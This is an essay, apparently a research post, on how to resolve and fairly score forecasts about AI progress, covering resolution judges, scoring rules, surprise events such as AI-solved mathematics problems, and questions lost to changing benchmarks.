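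A judge can settle a question when its written criteria fail. Metaculus' *When will an AI program be better than humans* was about when AI would make better forecasts than people on Metaculus. Metaculus annulled it, so none of its 185 forecasters got a score. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* had a fallback. If no direct test settled the matter, the question would resolve to its writer's own probability that an existing AI could out-forecast the community after four months of work by one engineer. This fallback was counterfactual, like the Othello question, but with one person as judge instead of a council, and it was sure to produce an answer.

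### The Bostrom question

The XPT also relied on one person's verdict. It asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030, 2050 and 2100 that AGI exists. Hadshar reports the median answers in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

| Group | People answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
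| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Naming one person makes the question easy to resolve, since Bostrom either affirms it or doesn't, but it did not bring the AI experts closer to agreement. The spread of their answers roughly tripled over the tournament, while the spread among the superforecasters shrank by 42%, though five AI experts are too few to prove much.

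After the tournament, the organisers ran a survey that asked directly about AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The 78 superforecasters who answered gave a median chance of 13% that it would arrive by 2070. Yet the survey respondents who had also answered the Bostrom question had given a median chance of 21% that he would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists.

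Some of this gap may come from the judge. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2050, as the survey defined it, were 13%. That is generous, because the superforecasters gave that figure for 2070. Even if Bostrom were certain to affirm AGI whenever it existed, he would also have to affirm it in about 9% of the cases in which it did not (8/87) for the total to reach 21%. The survey may also have produced less careful answers, because it offered no payment for accuracy and involved no team discussion. The difference in respondents may matter too, since most of the superforecasters who took the survey had not answered the Bostrom question. But forecasters could reasonably have thought that Bostrom would accept something less than the survey's definition, in which case their 21% is not a forecast of AGI in the survey's sense.

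Bostrom was born in 1973, so someone else will have to judge in his place in 2100. A forecast for that year therefore partly predicts what an unknown person will believe.

### Setting up a panel

The 2019 AI Forecasting Resolution Council, Metaculus and a few contests have each worked out parts of a sound procedure. The first step is to fix the wording, because judges who answer a paraphrase may settle a question that nobody forecast. On its request form, the council asked for a single exact text, which judges would answer and forecasters would see word for word, and a date for the verdict.

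The organisers then name the judges before forecasting opens. Choosing them later would let the organisers pick people whose views suit a known outcome. Members of the 2019 council were to sign a public pledge to vote on a set date. Long-running questions also need replacement judges, because judges retire, fall ill or lose interest. Metaculus may choose a suitable substitute when a member is unavailable, but naming reserves at the start would leave less to its discretion.

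Many people who understand AI well enough to judge it work for companies that build it. The 2019 council sought members from a range of organisations, which reduces bias but does not remove it. A stricter rule would have judges sit out any decision about their employer's systems or a direct rival's. Judges should also not compete on questions they decide. The writer of the Manifold question promised not to trade on it. Organisers have conflicts of interest too. Parallel Forecast planned to write the judges' briefings and, if there were too many requests, choose which requests the judges heard.

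An organiser who names a pool of 20 judges in advance and later draws five by lot can't choose a friendly panel for a particular question. Forecasters would also have less reason to study any one judge's quirks. The council's founders saw no need to limit its size, because they could pick at random who voted on each verdict.

The judges should not see the forecasts. If an unsure judge follows the crowd's probability, the crowd is scored as right because of its own forecast. The 20/20 Insight Prediction Contest promised to put disputed questions to at least three independent people who knew neither its hypotheses nor the entrants' identities. One question asked whether the Democrats would win a majority in the US Senate. They took 50 of the 100 seats and gained control through the vice president's tie-breaking vote, which many people called a majority. The criteria required 51 seats, so the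 answer remained no. Public platforms show everyone the current probability, so judges there would have to promise not to look.

The 2019 council planned to settle yes/no questions by majority vote and did not require members to give reasons. Not requiring reasons was probably a mistake, since the council's verdicts were meant to guide later cases. If the judges answered "yes" on the Othello question without a short written explanation, the next panel would not know how large a budget they had allowed or whether they had relied on methods published after 2020.

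Finally, forecasters need a way to challenge a verdict. Metaculus may change an answer if it turns out to have been wrong given the information available at the time. It demands stronger evidence for complaints about unclear criteria that nobody raised while the question was open, which is sensible because by then complainers know which reading would improve their score. Kleros, an online dispute service that some forecasters have suggested using for unclear questions, draws jurors at random and sends appeals to a larger jury. Appeals need their own deadline so that the ranking can become final.

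### Forecasting the judges instead of the event

As with LEAP's scenario question, forecasters scored on a verdict do best by predicting the verdict. This is harmless when the verdict is sure to match the event. In 2020 a COVID-19 forecasting project run by Open Philanthropy and Good Judgment asked how many cases and deaths would be "reported/estimated" by the end of March 2021. Because testing was limited, the estimated totals turned out far higher than the reported ones. Forecasters spent part of their effort guessing which figure the organisers would use.

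Questions that resolve to a probability have the same problem. The Manifold question about AI forecasters stood at 60% at one point. A trader who was certain that AI could beat the Metaculus community, but who expected the question's writer to end up 60% sure, had no reason to push the price higher, so the price reflected what traders expected the writer to think.

For valuation questions, the council's founders wanted evaluators chosen so that forecasting the underlying event would generally be easier than forecasting the evaluators' opinions. A famous judge can fail that test, because reading the judge's essays may help a forecaster more than studying AI would. A large, randomly drawn panel passes it more easily.

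Paying judges for agreeing with the majority, which has been proposed to make them more careful, would give them the same incentive as forecasters to predict other judges' decisions instead of examining the evidence. A group of judges could also collude.

### Judges whose standards move

Judges who decide in 2030 whether an AI system is "impressive" will have spent years using better AI than the forecasters had seen. They may take for granted abilities that once seemed remarkable and demand more than the forecasters had in mind. Their standards could also loosen. If companies and newspapers routinely call current systems AGI, a judge may accept the label for a system that would not have qualified when the question opened.

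An organiser can check whether the judges' standards have changed by having them grade the same examples twice, such as short stories written by AI and by people. The judges grade them once at the start and again at the deadline, mixed in with the new ones. If the old stories get lower marks the second time, the standard has risen, and the organiser can estimate by how much. This works for writing or code, but less well for a single judgment about whether AGI exists.

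Judges may also set the standard after they know the outcome. If nobody defines "Pulitzer-caliber" until there is an AI-written novel to judge, the judges will know which bettor each possible definition favours. They can avoid this by writing the definition before forecasting opens, with examples that would narrowly pass and others that would narrowly fail. The 2019 plan set aside an hour per batch for members to evaluate new questions, which would have been a natural time to write these definitions.

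Counterfactual questions are also prone to hindsight bias. Judges who meet in 2026 to decide what was possible with 2020 technology know which methods later worked, so those methods look more obvious to them than they were. Limiting the briefing to material published by the deadline helps, though judges can't forget what they know.

### What a wrong verdict costs

Suppose that an AI milestone has been reached. One forecaster had given it a 90% chance and another 60%. With a correct verdict, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.16. If the judges wrongly say no, the scores are 0.81 and 0.36. When the judges have a 20% chance of getting it wrong, the expected scores are

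0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17 for the forecast of 90%, and

0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.20 for the forecast of 60%.

| | Verdict always right | Verdict wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 90% | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Forecast of 60% | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Advantage of the 90% forecast | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The better forecaster loses four fifths of the expected advantage. At an error rate of 25% the two would tie.

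Things get worse if the milestone was never certain. Suppose its true chance was 90%, so that the first forecaster was exactly right. The chance of a "yes" verdict is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. The forecast of 90% has an expected score of 0.218 and the forecast of 60% has 0.212, so the less accurate forecaster comes out slightly ahead. A forecaster who believes 90% and knows the judges' error rate should report 74%. In general, with a belief q and an error rate e, the best report is

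q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

If the judge's error rate e is 20%, the forecaster's probability of a yes verdict stays between 20% and 80%, whatever the forecaster believes about the outcome. The scoring rule is still proper, but it rewards an honest forecast of the verdict rather than the outcome.

More judges help if their mistakes are unrelated. If each of five judges is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time, and the advantage in the table rises back to about 0.12. But if an ambiguous phrase misleads all five in the same way, they are no better than one. The 2019 council's wish for members from different fields and organisations therefore matters for accuracy as well as fairness.

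Judging errors matter even more for bets at long odds. Someone who gives odds of 10 to 1 stakes $10 to win $1. A bettor who is 97% sure expects to gain 0.97 × $1 − 0.03 × $10, or $0.67. If the judge has a 10% chance of deciding wrongly, the chance of winning the bet falls to 87.6%, and the bettor would expect to lose $0.36.

### How often judges agree

There is little direct evidence on how much judges disagree. Neither the 2019 council nor Metaculus appears to have published how its judges' votes split, so estimates have to come from similar tasks.

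Judges don't often disagree when the criteria are fairly clear. Three copies of one AI model disagreed on about 9% of the automatically written questions described earlier. Copies of the same model tend to share mistakes, so independent judges of similar accuracy would probably disagree more often.

Judgments of quality are much less consistent. In 2014 the organisers of the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed on 43 of them (26%). If each had accepted papers at random at the conference's usual rate of a little over 22%, they would have disagreed on about 35%, so they did only somewhat better than chance. If each paper had a correct decision and the committees made unrelated mistakes, 26% disagreement would mean that each committee was wrong about 15% of the time.

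Conference papers are hard to judge because committees have limited places and must choose among many papers of similar quality. A council asked whether a program could have mastered Othello would probably agree more often. A council asked whether a research plan seems plausible, or whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer, has a task much like a conference committee's, and the 20% error rate in the example may be close.

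## Leaving room for surprises without picking them afterwards

An organiser who reviews a year of forecasts in December can see what the question set missed. In 2026 the obvious candidates for missed questions come from mathematics. In September, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents under their direction had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, as Kakaes reported in *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. He had found the proof with the company's Claude models, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams,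 2026) reports that a day later independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had accepted it.

A review of AI forecasters that ignored these events would look absurd, especially after coverage such as Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) had reached the general public. But an organiser who adds them in December because they happened is selecting on outcomes, which favours forecasters who give high probabilities to everything.

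### The forecaster's dilemma

If people examine forecasts only after disasters, a forecaster can look good by always predicting disaster. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. One of their examples is the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter after a trial over their failure to warn the public. The scientists won their appeal, and the supreme court confirmed their acquittal in 2015. A seismologist who had predicted an earthquake every week would have avoided that charge despite being wrong almost every week.

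Judging forecasts only after surprises is misleading even when the surprises are minor. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, after which everyone wants to know whether the demand forecast was any good. If the manager checks only the days when the strawberries sold out, even a well-calibrated forecast will seem too low, because chance pushed demand up on those days in a way no forecaster could have predicted.

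Lerch and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part, μ, and an unpredictable part with twice the variance. The "perfect" forecaster knew μ and reported the correct distribution around it. The "unconditional" forecaster knew only how outcomes vary overall. The "extremist" also knew μ, but added 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes to every forecast. When μ was zero, its average value, the extremist gave an 85% chance to a top-5% outcome whose true chance was about 2%.

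They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Metaculus used when it reviewed its record on numerical questions about AI. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the value will be z or lower, and let y be the value that occurs. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

where 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y is at or below z, and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up the Brier scores on every question of the form "will the value be z or lower?", so a lower total is better.

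| Forecaster | Mean CRPS, all 10,000 outcomes | Mean CRPS, top 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst of the three over all outcomes, but on the top 5% beats a forecaster who made the best possible use of the same information. The same reversal occurs with the logarithmic score.

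The reversal happens only when outcomes are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made a large enough part of the outcome predictable, the perfect forecaster also won on the extreme outcomes. Breakthroughs in AI are about as hard to predict as anything people forecast, so scoring forecasters on a list of the year's breakthroughs is close to the worst case.

### Why extra weight for surprises rewards exaggeration

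A more careful organiser might keep every question and count the surprises more heavily. Suppose an event has probability q, and the organiser multiplies the Brier penalty by k if the event happens. A forecaster who reports p then expects a penalty of

kq(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest at

p = kq / (kq + 1 − q)

If events that happen count ten times as much as events that don't, a forecaster who believes 10% should report 53%. If events that don't happen count for nothing, the best report is 100% for anything that could possibly happen. Lerch and colleagues show more generally that when a weight w(y) depends on the outcome, forecasters do best by multiplying their true distribution by w and rescaling it to add up to 1, so the score is no longer proper.

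The repair is to attach the weight to the threshold z instead:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The organiser fixes w(z) before anyone knows y. Each threshold is an ordinary Brier question, and a sum of proper scores with fixed weights is still proper. The last column of the table shows scores with full weight on thresholds above 1.64, where the top 5% begins, and none on the rest. The extremist falls back to last place because it put most of the probability above 1.64 and the value was usually below that.

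The score in that column, which is built to focus on extremes, also barely separates a forecaster who knows a great deal from one who knows nothing special. The perfect forecaster scores 0.018 and the unconditional forecaster scores 0.019. A smoother weight separates them only a little better, with scores of 0.053 and 0.062.

Lerch and colleagues tested whether giving extreme outcomes more weight helps to identify the better of two forecasters. They compared a correct forecast with one whose tails were slightly too heavy, and counted how often a standard statistical test picked the correct one. The weighted scores generally did no better than the ordinary ones, and for regions far out in the tail, the plain logarithmic score was much more likely to find the difference. The 1933 Neyman–Pearson lemma explains much of this. It shows that the most powerful way to choose between two fully specified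 distributions is to add up the differences in logarithmic score over every observation, so a score that ignores ordinary outcomes loses evidence. The lemma applies exactly only when one of the two distributions is true, which no human forecaster's will be. Still, an organiser should weight thresholds only because large outcomes matter more to the reader, and should not expect the weighting to distinguish forecasters better.

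An organiser can also safely group questions by forecast instead of by outcome, for example by taking every forecast under 5% and counting how often the event happened. If someone made 200 such forecasts and 25 of the events occurred, that person underrates surprises.

### "No change" scores well until it fails

Keeping all the uneventful questions has a drawback, because people who rule out change score well during a long quiet spell. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked Metaculus forecasters about the period up to the end of June 2025. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000, and six were still open. The community settled on 1%, and no AI system solved one, so the forecast earned a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001.

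Suppose two forecasters had answered that question for every half-year from the start of 2021, one always giving 1% and the other always 10%. The answer was no for the first eleven half-years and yes for the twelfth, when AI settled Navier–Stokes.

| Forecaster | Mean Brier score, first 11 half-years | Mean Brier score, all 12 | Mean logarithmic score, all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 0.0001 | 0.082 | −0.39 |
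| Always 10% | 0.0100 | 0.077 | −0.29 |

Until mid-2026 the record of the first forecaster, who says 1%, looked a hundred times better. Then one event put the second forecaster ahead. One event doesn't prove that 10% was right, and under the Brier score another seven half-years without an event would put the first forecaster back in the lead. The logarithmic score penalizes a 1% forecast much more heavily when the event happens, which is a reason to prefer it when a list contains many unlikely events.

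Nassim Taleb, a former trader known for his work on rare events with huge effects, has a broader objection, part of which he and Tetlock set out in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). A yes/no bet pays the same however large the event is, while most real losses grow with its size. A forecaster who gives 5% to "more than 10,000 deaths" gets the same Brier score whether 11,000 people die or 11 million. In a later paper, *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables*, Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo criticised forecasting tournaments as a guide to such risks, since a single pandemic or war can outweigh everything in the earlier record.

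Tetlock, Yunzi Lu and Barbara Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts judge probabilities, not to measure the far tail. Helping analysts do this takes questions that resolve quickly. They argued that improving those judgments does not stop anyone from preparing for a catastrophe.

Taleb is right about the limits of what yes/no questions can measure but, as Tetlock says, they were not meant to measure how well people forecast rare, extreme events. Taleb's objection applies when someone treats a good score on short-run questions as evidence of that ability.

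### Whole distributions and fixed lists

Organisers cannot list every surprise, but they can choose question formats in advance that leave room for one. The simplest change is to ask for a full distribution instead of a probability at one threshold. This partly answers Taleb's objection, because the penalty then grows with the size of the miss.

The range of a distribution can hide a surprise as easily as a threshold can. In Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which is about a Millennium problem, forecasters could not distinguish between dates before the start of 2030. Someone who expected a solution in 2026 had to give the same answer as someone who expected one in 2029. By June 2026, the 17 forecasters had put 26.5% of their probability before 2030, with a median of December 2035. The range should therefore start on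 the date the question opens, even if the first few years seem unlikely to be needed.

The way an organiser divides the range into bins may also affect the forecasts. One Manifold user created two almost identical questions about the year in which AI would solve a Millennium problem. Traders gave 2025–2029 a 55% chance in the version with bins of 20 years or more, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, and 31% in the version with bins of five or six years, *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*. Few people traded on either, and the two prices may come from different days, so the bins might not explain the whole gap. Still, a 24-point difference on the same event is a reason not to read much into either number.

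A question that counts successes on a fixed list works well when forecasters expect some breakthrough but can't tell which. Suppose an organiser had asked in January 2026 how many of the six open Millennium problems AI would solve that year, with options 0, 1, 2, and 3 or more. Forecasters C and D both think there is an 80% chance of none. C expects any success to be a one-off. D thinks whatever solves one problem will probably solve others soon after.

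The organiser scores each forecaster by adding up the Brier scores on "at least one", "at least two" and "at least three". This sum is the CRPS for a count. If the answer is two, C's score is 0.80² + 0.98² + 0.01² = 1.60 and D's is 0.80² + 0.86² + 0.08² = 1.39.

| Problems solved | C's probability | D's probability | C's score if this happens | D's score if this happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.07 |
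| 1 | 18% | 6% | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1% | 6% | 1.60 | 1.39 |
| 3 or more | 1% | 8% | 2.58 | 2.23 |

By early December, AI had solved two of the six problems. A yes/no question on whether it would solve any of them would have given both forecasters a score of 0.64, even though D understood something about 2026 that C did not.

A count taken on a single date can miss important events that happen just afterwards, so an organiser should ask for the count at several dates. Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems* was about the count on 1 May 2026. Its 118 forecasters gave "two" a 29% chance and "more than two" an 8% chance, and the answer was one or fewer. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI announced that a model had resolved a well-known geometry conjecture of Paul Erdős, which Williams treats as the start of an extraordinary six months.

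The top answer option can also be too broad. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, by Williams's count, and in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder says that AI, or people relying heavily on it, recently solved dozens of open problems. On any long list of moderately hard problems, "3 or more" would have covered everything from a good year to an unprecedented one.

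Someone must also draw up the list. The Manifold question *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* uses Wikipedia's page of open conjectures as it stood on 1 August 2025. This is a good way to avoid hand-picking, because nobody edited the page with this question in mind. In December 2025 traders gave a 13% chance of a success before 2027. They also rated a success before 2032 (65%) likelier than one before 2033 (63%), which is impossible. The question is of limited use after the first proof, because it resolves the same way whether AI solves one conjecture or fifty.

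### Credit for expecting something unlisted

A forecaster may be confident that something important will happen without knowing what. An organiser can give credit for this by publishing a list of possible events and adding an option for anything outside it. For example, the organiser might list 20 possible breakthroughs in January, name a panel to choose the most important result of the year, and ask for the probability that the panel's choice will not be on the list. The answer is yes or no, so the Brier score applies.

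The panel now has to decide what was important, which brings the usual problems of relying on judges. The probability also depends on how well the organiser wrote the list, so forecasters are partly predicting the organiser's work. The option does not distinguish a forecaster who correctly imagined the missing event from one who only guessed that the list was incomplete.

Open-ended questions leave more room for surprises because people answer in their own words. When LEAP's staff asked panelists to name the main limitations of AI, they offered ten $200 prizes for the best reasoning. Murphy and colleagues had told panelists that they would be likely to win by proposing an important limitation that few others mentioned but many would accept on reflection. This encourages original ideas before the outcome is known, but it is not a proper score. Staff voted on the winners in 2025, so the prizes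 went to ideas that already sounded convincing then, and a panelist with a correct but outlandish idea might have won nothing.

It is better to turn such answers into questions for everyone. Suppose one forecaster nominates an event that the others would not have thought of. The organiser writes criteria for it, the nominator gives it 20%, and the rest give it 2%. If it happens, the nominator's Brier score is 0.64 and the others' is 0.96. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.04 and 0.0004. Lower scores are better, so the nominator does better than the others if the event happens and worse if it doesn't. Each person needs a limit on nominations, or the most prolific will fill the list with their own preoccupations.

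### Schedules and random draws

Adding new questions on a fixed schedule lets a list keep up with events, as LEAP does with its regular surveys. Its 13th wave included a question on the chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and the superforecasters' answer was 10%, according to Williams. The Riemann proof came out in November. If the institute counts it, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.81. A list that closed in January could not have shown whether people had adjusted to the news from September.

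Questions written on a schedule follow the news, which is acceptable as long as the writers finish them before the answers are known. But writers who can add a question at any time can wait until an event looks likely. They should commit in advance to the dates, the number of questions in each batch and the share for each topic, and they should keep every question they publish. Even then, a schedule favours forecasters who react quickly over those who saw the change coming years before, so it works best alongside a few questions that stay open for a long time. For example, isinlor (2020) opened a Metaculus question on whether AI would solve the next Millennium problem, and in November 2025 forecasters put the chance at 38%.

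An organiser can avoid choosing which questions to score by drawing them at random from a wide pool, perhaps one written by several people with different views of AI. Every question in the pool has the same chance of selection, so a forecaster's average score on the drawn questions is an unbiased estimate of their average on the whole pool.

But a small random draw will often miss the surprises. If 20 questions in a pool of 1,000 turn out to be major surprises, a draw of 50 has about a 35% chance of including none of them, and a draw of 200 has about a 1% chance. The organiser can reduce the problem by drawing a set number of questions from each topic. If resolving questions takes the most effort, forecasters can answer the whole pool while the organiser resolves only a random sample, which doesn't change the best answer to each question. Neither method helps with events that no question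 in the pool covers.

### The Millennium Prize question

LEAP asked its experts a version of the Millennium question in August and September 2025, about a year before the Navier–Stokes result. They gave the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the problems by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median answers of 10%, 20% and 60%. For 2040, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or less, and another quarter put it at 81% or more.

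As forecasts of what AI could do, the medians were much too low. Many of the more optimistic panelists had relied on a January 2025 claim by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. Skeptics tended to ignore this or dismiss it as a corporate pronouncement. Some thought such problems needed conceptual leaps beyond the current kind of AI. One quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of them. A different company settled Navier–Stokes about 20 months after Hassabis spoke.

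Those forecasts can't be scored as soon as someone finds a proof. LEAP's criteria require credible reports from the Clay institute of a solution, and the answer defaults to no without them. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who co-wrote the LEAP paper, went through the Clay institute's rules in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The Clay institute recognises a solution only after publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years. A solution would therefore have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. Mayland gave probabilities of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

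His and the median expert's scores now depend on how fast the institute works:

| When the Clay institute confirms a solution | Median expert's mean Brier score | Mayland's mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| From 2028 to 2030 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| From 2031 to 2040 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The middle row is probably the most likely, since two years from autumn 2026 is autumn 2028. But the prize for the only problem solved earlier, the Poincaré conjecture, came more than seven years after the solution, and a similar delay would push the answer past 2030. The experts' forecasts would then look excellent, even though AI had solved the problem long before the median expert expected. LEAP's staff might also accept a statement from the institute that falls short of a prize, which the criteria allow.

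Many panelists who gave low answers also cited the two-year rule, so the 10% for 2027 reflects that rule as well as their views about AI. Mayland suggested that the question's detailed terms might explain why others gave lower answers than he did for 2030. An organiser who wants to test views about AI should let a question resolve when a named group of mathematicians, or a set of proof-checkers, accepts the proof. The institute's confirmation could be a separate question.

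Other questions about the Riemann hypothesis were narrow in ways that their writers may not have noticed. In December 2025, traders on the Manifold question *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* put the chance at 5%. Someone who correctly expected AI to prove the hypothesis in 2026, but thought that OpenAI would do it, will lose. In *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, traders gave 8% to a collaboration between people and AI, 3% to AI alone and 86% to no proof. That question requires publication in a prestigious peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge released computer code instead of a conventional paper, so the proof may not qualify for some time, even though it has been checked more thoroughly than any earlier attempt.

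### Who failed when nobody asked

The Riemann proof was a surprise on questions that had been listed in advance. Forecasters on several sites could give a probability for it, or for the Millennium problems as a group, and most of the probabilities were low. The hypothesis was easy to list because it had been famous for more than a century, and Nick Bostrom had used it in *Superintelligence* as an example of a task for a dangerous AI. After the proof, Williams reports, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called it "the singular math result that had been named, in advance" as a warning sign.

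Two other results of 2026 were harder to write questions about in advance. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the idea that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponentially more time to solve as it grows. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow discussed the refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. In December, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, the idea that a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly.

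Neither result settles a Millennium problem. The refutation leaves P versus NP open, and the Poincaré conjecture on the Clay Institute's list is a different one that Grigori Perelman had already proved. Forecasters who answered LEAP's question therefore made no prediction about either result. The Manifold question on 129 conjectures covers them only if Wikipedia's page listed them on 1 August 2025.

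An organiser might search every forecasting site for earlier questions on these two results. The search is worth doing as a check on the people who write questions, but any forecasts it finds are no basis for ranking forecasters, because the organiser was looking for something that happened. To rank them fairly, the organiser would have to search just as hard for questions about conjectures that survived the year. Without those questions, everyone who gave high probabilities wins, as the extremist did.

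The search can measure coverage. Suppose an independent panel lists the 25 most important AI developments of the year, and questions published beforehand covered 10 of them. The coverage rate is 40%. Choosing the list in hindsight does no harm, because the list isn't used to score anyone's probabilities. If the questions covered eight of the 10 developments in industry but only two of the 15 in science, the writers know to look for more ideas in science next year.

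Question writers could raise their coverage rate by publishing thousands of questions, so the rate means little without the number of questions. A site that covers 10 developments with 200 questions has done better than one that needs 5,000. The questions also need to be specific. "Will AI produce a major result in mathematics?" would have covered everything in this section, but forecasts on it wouldn't have shown which forecasters understood what was coming.

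## Dropped, unanswered and overlapping questions

Even if an organiser starts with a fair list of questions, they can rarely score all of them a year later, because companies stop publishing figures, researchers change their tests, some deadlines are still years away, and forecasters leave some questions unanswered. The remaining questions can then differ systematically from the original list, which is called survivorship bias. The average return of today's investment funds has the same bias, because it leaves out funds that closed after doing badly.

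Losing questions at random only makes a ranking noisier, but losing them for reasons connected to their answers biases it.

### When a company drops a risk category

The median respondent to the AI Digest survey gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its persuasion risk rating to high in 2025. AI Digest annulled the question because OpenAI removed the category that April, as Epoch AI reports.

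The other three questions about OpenAI's ratings all resolved yes, and the median forecasts on them have a mean Brier score of 0.26. If the persuasion question had resolved yes, the mean over all four would have been 0.28, and if it had resolved no, 0.23. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, so whether the median forecasts beat that baseline depends on the missing answer.

Annulling the persuasion question protected forecasters who expected all four ratings to rise. Someone who gave each rise a 90% chance has a mean score of 0.01 on the three questions that resolved. If the persuasion question had resolved no, their mean score would have worsened to 0.21.

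Annulment rules also change the best answer to a question. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that the company will drop the category, and a 40% chance that it will raise the rating if it keeps the category. The forecaster should answer 40% if dropping the category annuls the question, but 28% (0.7 × 0.4) if it counts as a no. Forecasters therefore need to know the rule before they answer.

The criteria can name a substitute measure, such as an outside evaluator's rating of the same danger, or send the question to a resolution council. In this case, the council could have applied OpenAI's 2023 definition of high persuasion risk to the company's latest model. If neither option works, the organiser can publish the ranking without the question, with it resolved yes and with it resolved no, to show whether the missing answer affects the order.

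### When a test changes during the year

The AI Digest survey also asked for the best score on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, at the end of 2025. In July, the maintainers replaced the tasks with corrected versions in the same place online. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), about ten people spent roughly two months fixing more than 300 reported faults. Some websites had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors. Some grading programs rejected correct work, such as line spacing set in a valid way that the programmers had not foreseen. Users had little reason to report such faults, and some changed the tasks to get higher scores.

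The maintainers say they mostly changed the grading and rewrote instructions only when necessary, to keep scores continuous. Epoch AI examined all 361 tasks and found that the update had changed most of the instructions, and that the maintainers had changed about another 10% since.

Making an unfairly graded task passable raises scores without any improvement in AI, which helps people who forecast high scores. Some of the changes may have lowered scores instead, because they added restrictions such as allowing only a program's built-in features. Suppose one person forecast 60% and another 70%. The recorded result was 72.6%, so the second forecaster was closer. The first would have been closer if the result had been under 65%, so the update changed the winner only if it added more than 7.6 points, or about 28 tasks, which is possible because it included more than 300 repairs.

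Question writers should name the version of a test in the criteria and commit to having someone run a saved copy of it at the deadline. If that is impossible, the organiser can run the same AI model on both versions and adjust the result by the difference. Even a saved copy isn't fully stable, because about a tenth of OSWorld's tasks use live websites. The problem will also recur, since the maintainers released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026, according to the *OSWorld* project site.

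Sometimes a test stays the same but nobody runs all of it. The recorded result on RE-Bench, the machine-learning test in the same survey, was 1.13, close to the median forecast of 1.1. But that result came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. The highest achievable score ranges from 1.25 to 2.53 across tasks, so the average depends on which two were missing. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested, in which case the forecast was too low. An organiser can prevent this by setting aside money to run the missing tests.

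### When a test wears out

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI models can fix real software problems. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the grading tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

Familiar problems raise scores, which helps people who forecast high ones, while faulty grading lowers scores and helps people who forecast low ones. The AI Digest question had a median forecast of 88% and a result of 80.9%. Before OpenAI published its audit, Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems explained the shortfall, because earlier analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%. It also found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it had tested, so the median respondent was expecting a single model to do slightly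 better than all of those models combined.

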